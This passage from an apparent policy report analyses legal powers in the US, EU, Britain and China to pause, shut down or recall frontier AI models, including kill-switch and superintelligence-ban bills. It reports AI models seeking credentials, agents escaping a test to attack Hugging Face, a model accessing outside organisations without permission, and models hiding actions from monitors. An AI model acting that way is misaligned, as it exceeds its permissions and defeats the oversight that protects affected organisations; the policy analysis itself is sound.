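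The exception for repairs is the hardest to write because researchers often have to retrain a model to find out whether they have fixed it, and the same training can make it more capable. A limit of 10²³ operations per experiment would allow useful work while adding only about 0.04% to the computing already spent on the run. The order would also need an overall limit, since a thousand such experiments would use as much computing as 12 days of the original run.

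Officials should serve the order on the cloud provider as well as the developer. The developer knows which programs belong to the training run, but the provider can cut off the chips if the developer disobeys. If the same chips also run an older model for customers, who might include hospitals, the provider should cut off the chips only as a last resort.

Inspectors could check compliance partly through electricity use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates, while a small group of chips can answer a customer's question by itself, so inspectors with the provider's records could probably tell the two apart. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of the time producing attempts at a task, which looks a lot like serving customers. To detect it, inspectors would also need the developer's logs.

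A small violation could matter. If the company secretly used 5,000 equivalent chips elsewhere for 90 days, it could carry out 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 15% of what the run had used before the pause and enough for a great deal of reinforcement learning.

The checkpoints also need protection. The company could encrypt them and split the key with the agency, so that neither could run the model alone. This seems better than giving the government its own copy, which spies could steal, or deleting the files, which would destroy evidence investigators need.

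Finally, the order needs an expiry date and a test for restarting. Under a 45-day limit like the FRONTIER Act's, the order would lapse on day 75 unless the secretary renewed it. To restart sooner, the company might have to show that it had found out why the model tried to get the credentials and that the repaired version no longer did so. It could then resume from the last checkpoint and finish in another 28 days. If the fault began on day 20, the company might have to return to that point and lose ten days' work.

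At a rent of $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 45 days would cost $324 million. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers, but regaining its lead over competitors would be harder.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. It would cover a company that offers others a system whose computing cost more than $100 million at market prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A company without revenue would be exempt, as it would be from the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties, though CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security,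 could change these definitions by rule.

The homeland security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the system.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
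- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill is broader, since only the second trigger requires any harm, so a model that once hid a harmless action from a monitor would qualify. The bill is also narrower in one respect, because the secretary could act only after an incident, even if there were a convincing prediction of one.

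The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense for tests that stay in the laboratory, where developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But the July attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so the exclusion might cover it too. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) presents that attack as part of the background to the bill. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents had left their environment, but Congress could settle the question by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test.

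An order must be proportionate to the incident. The bill lists actions that concern running a model and giving people access to it, not training. Because the bill says an order "may include" these actions, the secretary might try to order a halt to training as well. The company would reply that Congress would have mentioned something so important. In the San Francisco example, the secretary could probably make the company stop using the checkpoint, but whether the secretary could stop the training run is much less clear.

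After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check that it had, inspecting the premises if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days, a much clearer route to court than Anthropic had in June. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

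A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum. Other violations could carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

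### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. In March he introduced a moratorium on new data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would have restricted the supply of computing but let developers keep training models in existing data centres.

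The September bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had proposed a wider definition three weeks earlier. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely matched human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so.

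The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

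The condition for ending the pause is a serious weakness. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and the Senate could do the same by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. The sponsors may accept this risk, since they think developers shouldn't proceed without rules. But a deadline would give the department's officials a reason to finish.

The permanent ban covers more than superintelligence itself. According to Reason, it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, including a system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, to modify its own functions, to deceive humans and to help design weapons of mass destruction.

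Reason argues this would outlaw the leading models already in use, because the sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That seems right on a literal reading. Casar could answer that a ban must start before superintelligence exists, since nobody may be able to enforce one afterwards. This is a good reason to ban some precursors, but it doesn't explain why the bill treats a system that automates a few experiments like one that can run a laboratory without people. The ban on possession would also apply to customers who had downloaded such a model.

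Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Companies would face forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk. Dissolving a company would not destroy its models, but according to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer. He says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would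 deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a bill might attract some Republicans, but it would still have to define how much developers may use AI to build better AI.

### Who pulls the trigger

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for AI kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They cite a poll in which half of American adults said development should pause, so Congress may come under pressure to act before it has good answers to these questions.

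The Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, make the decisions. But the government's main experience of testing frontier models is at CAISI, in the Commerce Department, which the secretary would only have to consult. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a department that doesn't exist yet would eventually make the decisions.

The second question is difficult because many other products depend on a frontier model. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, and suggests measures such as moving customers to an earlier version. It does not expressly require the same consideration before an emergency order is issued, although the order must be proportionate.

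Under the Kill Switch Act, officials must wait for an incident before they can act, which may be too late if the model can copy itself. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause every model above a computing threshold, including models that have shown no sign of danger. A better trigger for a pause order would be a finding that a particular model has dangerous abilities or has tried to evade control, even if nobody has been hurt.

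### The NSA's request on cryptography

The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies could refuse the request. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

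The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

This is some evidence that a frontier company can decline a security agency's request, but the companies may have slowed some work privately or may still be negotiating. They also voluntarily restricted access, which dealt with part of the problem. In June, OpenAI had given the government much more of what it wanted by limiting GPT-5.6 to approved customers. The difference may be that a company needs the government's goodwill more for a launch than for research, or that two companies find it easier to refuse together.

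The NSA has tried persuasion in this field before. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private individual, warned an engineering society that publishing work on encryption might violate arms export rules. In 1981 a panel of academics recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes but had no general power to block publication.

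The US government has no obvious general power to stop private cryptography research. It can restrict some exports of cryptographic technology, impose secrecy on patent applications and control work that it pays for. None of these powers would clearly let it stop employees in California from using their company's own model to look for cryptographic weaknesses.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, and a secret weakness could help it do that. A short delay while engineers replace a weak system is easier to justify than an open-ended pause in which the agency helps decide who may know about the problem.

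### Constitutional limits on a pause

A president would need a statute to turn such a request into an order. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Without a statute, a presidential order to stop training would probably fail for the same reason. If Congress passed a law, a developer could still argue that it violated freedom of speech, took property without compensation, denied a fair procedure or gave officials too much discretion.

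**Code as speech.** The closest precedents also come from cryptography. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and needed an export licence to publish its source code. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it takes place. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadlines and no adequate court review. The decision isn't binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in 2000.

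*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the four states its court covers. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do things, so the government may regulate it if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary.

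These cases help a developer less than they may seem to. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish text that other people could read. A company running a private training job isn't communicating with anyone, and people can't read the resulting weights the way they can read source code. A pause order that left staff free to publish papers and discuss their methods would restrict much less speech than the old encryption rules did.

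The company's best reply is that the finished model would produce speech, and that the government can't avoid the First Amendment by halting the model's development. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it singled out the press. The company's argument would be strong if officials paused a model because of its political answers, but much weaker if they paused it because it had broken into computers, since that reason doesn't depend on any opinion the model might express.

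An order that stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing their cryptographic findings would raise a far more serious problem, because it would keep human researchers from communicating an idea. Courts presume that such prior restraints are unconstitutional. A federal judge did temporarily stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

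The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A temporary restriction on using property is usually not a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe automatically required compensation. Judges normally weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action.

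A case about a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, is even closer. Its owners built it to reprocess used reactor fuel, but in the late 1970s the federal government stopped commercial reprocessing because it risked spreading nuclear weapons. The owners sought compensation and lost in a federal appeals court in 1988. A developer under a 45-day pause would have a weaker claim, because it could keep selling its older models and resume the run later.

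The government is more likely to owe the company compensation if it seizes or destroys the weights. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property and that the government must normally pay when it takes possession of someone's goods. The government could argue that it may destroy dangerous property without paying, as it may destroy infected cattle. If that argument failed, it could owe billions of dollars. An order that keeps encrypted weights in the company's possession is therefore safer, both legally and practically.

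Officials can sometimes act before giving notice and a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. The owner could ask for temporary relief and was entitled to a decision within five days. The Kill Switch Act has the same five-day period, but a request would count as refused if officials didn't respond in time, which gives the company less protection. The Act also sets no expiry date for orders, which would be hard to defend if an order lasted for months after the emergency.

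Criminal penalties also raise a problem of vagueness. A person must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids, and a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is a very uncertain standard for a 20-year sentence. The six listed traits make the offence clearer, but an engineer still couldn't know exactly when a tool begins to "greatly accelerate" research. A judge might uphold the law by reading it narrowly.

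**Delegation.** Congress may let officials fill in the details of a law if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law for breaking this rule since 1935, and it upheld a broad telecommunications programme in 2025. A law that let the secretary pause a specific model if there was evidence of danger would almost certainly satisfy the rule.

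A more realistic problem is that courts require Congress to speak clearly before they accept that an agency has a power of great economic and political importance. A judge might therefore refuse to read the Kill Switch Act's "may include" as permission to stop training. The bill's penalties might also need to change. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud without a jury trial, and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would surely claim the same right.

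### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Leaders of rival companies have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the same office, also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development.

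A company can pause by itself without much antitrust risk, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026, but agreeing with competitors to pause is riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. A joint pause would delay better products, and customers might pay more for the old ones in the meantime.

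Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls, and the settlement prohibited such agreements. AI companies that agreed to delay a model would have a better motive than the carmakers, since they would be holding back something dangerous rather than something that reduced harm. But they would have to persuade a judge that customers are better off without a better product, which is close to what the engineers argued.

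Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. To avoid early dismissal, the subscribers will need facts that plausibly suggest a real agreement. Executives who separately urge the government to slow the industry are lobbying, which antitrust law generally protects, even when they would benefit. The case would look much stronger if private messages showed that one company had delayed a model in return for a rival's promise to do the same. The subscribers could then claim three times their losses.

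The threat of such a lawsuit may discourage useful talks long before any agreement. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions, while Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because companies can usually share information about a jailbreak or a test without much risk but need better protection before they discuss release dates or limits on training. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

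A binding order avoids most of the antitrust problem because obeying the government is not an agreement with a competitor. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a California city's rent controls, which fixed the prices of competing landlords, because the city had imposed the limits and the landlords had not agreed on anything. If a valid federal law required five developers to stop training above a certain level, each could obey without risking antitrust liability. They would still risk liability if they secretly agreed to stay below that level.

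Informal government approval gives much less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along. If the companies that signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September added a pause to it, Trump's approval would not by itself make the pause legal. The Defense Production Act offers a more formal route, an antitrust defence for supervised agreements.

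California could also impose a pause without making the companies parties to an antitrust conspiracy. If it instead let them negotiate the terms, they would be immune from federal antitrust law only if the state had clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervised the result. A state official would have to review the substance of the limits and have the power to reject them, so filing the agreement with the state would not be enough.

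## Powers over AI developers in the EU, Britain and China

The European Union can make a developer take a model off its market. China reviews chatbots before the public can use them, while Britain has no general power to block a release. None of the three has a law designed to stop a company from training a model, although each might try to use other laws to do so. They differ most in their powers over staff, because China can keep its researchers from leaving the country.

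### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (*Article 2*). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. Developers don't need permission to release such a model, but they must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building one. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

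The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Its online edition of the Act sets out four powers:

- *Article 91* lets it demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance.
- *Article 92* lets it test a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, when that information is not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk.
- *Article 93* lets it request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".
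- *Article 101* lets it fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

A "request" under Article 93 is an order in practice, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but, surprisingly, a recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would presumably argue that EU law's general rule of proportionality obliges the Commission to try milder measures before a recall.

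*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Testers can ask for the model's weights, the servers that host it and every kind of access the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they were testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

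This interim power is the closest the EU comes to blocking a release in advance, but it may not survive a legal challenge. The Act doesn't mention interim orders, and it authorised the Commission only to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. A developer could argue that a power to ban a product goes beyond both. The Commission's best answer is that an interim order is just an early use of Article 93.

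Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul an order, though it must normally obey in the meantime.

### What the Commission has used so far

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, but according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information.

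The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that they went to more than 30 recipients, most of them companies without regular informal contact with the AI Office. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

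*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that the Commission addressed OpenAI and Anthropic by name in October. It was investigating OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office found insufficient. In November the AI Office asked for more. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

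Bloomberg then reported that formal investigations could open as early as December (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. This testing was probably not compulsory, since Anthropic, at least, had offered ENISA access to Mythos.

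The European Commission is moving slowly partly by choice. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice". It also has few staff for tougher enforcement. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. That is more than the 30 or so at CAISI, the US testing centre, but the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. A panel of 60 outside experts can alert the office to systemic risks, and the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control.

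In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups also urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they use. This seems more urgent than larger fines, since a recall will be hard to defend in court if the evidence is mainly the developer's own reports.

### Testing and training under the Act

Article 2 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reads this as exempting both the main training run and later improvements to the model. Lawyers quoted in press coverage of the October requests argue that it also exempts tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

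The Commission has two good replies. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and "development" would mean little if the Act did not apply before release. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it would not protect a company whose agents ran on a released model during a test.

A third, weaker reply would be that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which could cover an attack on a real company. But an escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on whether a system meets the rules.

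The Commission can therefore probably demand better containment from a company that already sells a high-risk model in the EU. Its power to stop the company from training the next model is more doubtful, because the strongest measures in Article 93 concern only a model's availability on the market.

Data protection law comes closer to a power to halt development. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority can forbid a company to process personal data, including for training. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice. But a regulator can issue such an order only for a breach of privacy rules, not because a model is dangerous, and the developer can go on training with other data.

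### Mistral's host and American companies' market

The EU is mainly a market for Anthropic and OpenAI. If the Commission recalled a Claude model, Anthropic would have to stop offering it in the EU's 27 member states, but could keep training it in the United States and selling it to Americans. Anthropic could also leave the EU altogether, but it would lose its European customers, and the Commission could still fine it for earlier violations, up to a limit based on its worldwide turnover.

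Mistral is based in France, so it can't leave the EU as easily as a foreign developer could, and a recall would shut it out of its home market. But the AI Act gives the Commission no more power over European companies than over foreign ones. On the ordinary reading of Article 93, Mistral could keep training a recalled model near Paris and offer it to customers in Brazil.

The EU's AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so France holds most of the host-country powers. It can block or set conditions on some foreign investments in companies that work on AI. If there is a serious threat to the life of the nation, the government can requisition goods and services by decree, which might include a data centre. No French law clearly authorises an order to stop training a model because it is unsafe.

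France also has an unusual power over who can work in sensitive laboratories. It can designate these laboratories, including private ones, as restricted zones, where newcomers need official approval to work. The government doesn't generally publish the zones' locations, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral has one.

The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice that asks developers to carry out background checks on people who could get access to a model's weights. Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but they do the checks themselves, and the Commission can't order them to dismiss anyone.

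### Britain and Google DeepMind

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, but companies take part voluntarily and the institute can't stop a release. To stop Google DeepMind, ministers would need to use a law written for another purpose.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is Britain's most obvious source of power over AI developers. Ministers can "call in" a deal that gives someone control of a company or asset if they suspect a risk to national security. They can then block the deal, reverse it or impose conditions, such as limits on who may see sensitive technology. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

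The Act covers intellectual property as well as companies. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, the first deal it blocked under the Act.

But every power in the Act depends on a deal that changes who controls a company or asset, so training a model doesn't trigger any of them. Ministers can't reopen Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the Act reaches back only to 12 November 2020. The Act can apply to transfers within a group, so it might cover a transfer of weights or algorithms from DeepMind to a Google company in California. However, the Alphabet companies that pay for DeepMind's research may own the results from the start, in which case there would be no such transfer to review.

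Ministers could try to argue that each business customer who licenses a model acquires a right to use an asset. They would then have to treat a product launch as thousands of separate acquisitions and find a security risk in each. This argument is at least as strained as the US government's theory that using Fable 5 was an export.

Under the Export Control Act 2002, British ministers can require a licence to export specified technology, including electronically. They could add model weights to the list by order, without a new Act of Parliament. This would be useless if the weights were already on Google's servers in the United States, which seems much more likely than DeepMind keeping the only copy of a model in London.

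The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the best legal basis for an order to stop training. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, ministers can make temporary regulations that prohibit specified activities or requisition property. The emergency must be happening or about to happen, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or a week after ministers present them to Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse.

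A model that was shutting down power stations would meet this test, but an alarming laboratory result probably wouldn't. No government appears to have used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Google could also continue its work in California.

The Home Office can influence who works at DeepMind by refusing visas to foreign researchers, and the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass trade secrets to a foreign power. But security clearances are for people who need access to government secrets or sensitive sites, and ministers have no general power to vet DeepMind's employees or choose who may work on Gemini.

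On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

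None of this gives ministers a new power over DeepMind. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense, because Britain can't stop a Gemini model without American help. But an international agreement could take years to negotiate, and a domestic law could meanwhile make testing compulsory and let inspectors see the work done in London.

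### China's registration rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies introduced rules for generative AI services in August 2023. A company offering one to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this condition broadly enough to cover most general chatbots. They call the process filing, but it works much like a licence because officials examine the model and the company normally waits for their approval before launching it. They had approved 302 services by the end of 2024.

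A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 shows what regulators look for. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks and tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. Of the three hosts, China has the firmest control over model releases, but it uses that control mainly for censorship and consumer protection.

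China's 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use. It is also doubtful whether they cover a company that only publishes weights for developers abroad. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules, but not downloaded copies of its model.

Under separate research ethics rules, in force since December 2023, a company's ethics committee must approve certain research before it begins, including work on models that can mobilise the public and on highly autonomous systems for dangerous settings. Outside experts then normally review the decision. The rules could give officials a way to stop a training run, but the company appoints the committee, and outsiders can't see how strictly the rules are applied to large models.

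Chinese officials may not need a specific law to stop an AI developer's work. In November 2020 they halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start and soon after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. An AI developer privately told to stop training would have little hope of overturning the order in court.

### Travel limits and the promised Chinese law

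China has also restricted travel by AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In March that year, The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. A year later, according to the Financial Times, officials barred two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought, from leaving the country during a review of the sale.

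China's exit law lets the state stop a citizen from leaving if it decides the trip could endanger national security. It is unclear how far the reported travel limits rely on that law, since employers may hold the passports themselves. The limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit researchers and for foreign agents to approach them, but they don't prevent an employee in Hangzhou from copying files.

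On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. A life-cycle rule could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 rules leave out. The announcement doesn't yet bind any developer. The government's 2023 legislative programme had already included a draft AI law, but no comprehensive law followed.

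The table compares what each host could do as of early December 2026.

| | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it block a release? | Yes, within the EU market; no approval needed beforehand | Not in general; only through a deal, an export or an emergency | Yes, for public services in mainland China |
| Can it stop training? | No clear power under the AI Act; privacy regulators can forbid the use of personal data | Only through temporary emergency regulations | Possibly through ethics review; probably through informal instructions |
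| Can it control who works on a model? | Not directly; France can restrict access to sensitive laboratories | Partly, through visas and conditions on deals | Partly; it can stop citizens from leaving |
| What has it used on AI developers? | Information requests, including to OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary testing | Security assessments, filing and reported travel limits |
| Main weakness | A recalled model can stay in use elsewhere | Google can continue the work in California | Tests focus on content, and internal use is exempt |

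## How personnel vetting works and what employment law allows

The US government vets people before giving them access to classified information, but it has no general power to vet the staff of private AI companies. These companies do their own checks, and employment law limits what they may ask and how they may use the answers. Congress does require private employees in nuclear power and research on dangerous pathogens to pass checks before they start sensitive work. Either system could be adapted for people with access to model weights.

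### The steps of a US security clearance

A security clearance lets a person see classified information at one of three levels: Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide from the research organisation RAND, set out six steps:

1. A federal agency, or a company that does classified work for one, sponsors the person for a job that needs access. Nobody can apply alone.
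2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on matters such as past jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and may have to give fingerprints.
3. The agency checks the answers against databases. It may grant an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time.
4. An investigator verifies the answers, searches records and may interview the applicant and people who know them.
5. An adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency, decides whether the applicant is eligible.
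6. The government enrols the person in continuous vetting, a system of automated checks.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95% of these investigations. It conducts over two million a year, including checks for jobs that need no clearance, according to its *Personnel Security*. A clearance can take several months or longer. DCSA now uses AI to make "little tiny decisions" that it then passes to a human, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

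Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive that covers contractors as well as government employees. The guidelines on foreign influence and finances matter most for espionage. Others include allegiance, drinking, drugs and criminal conduct.

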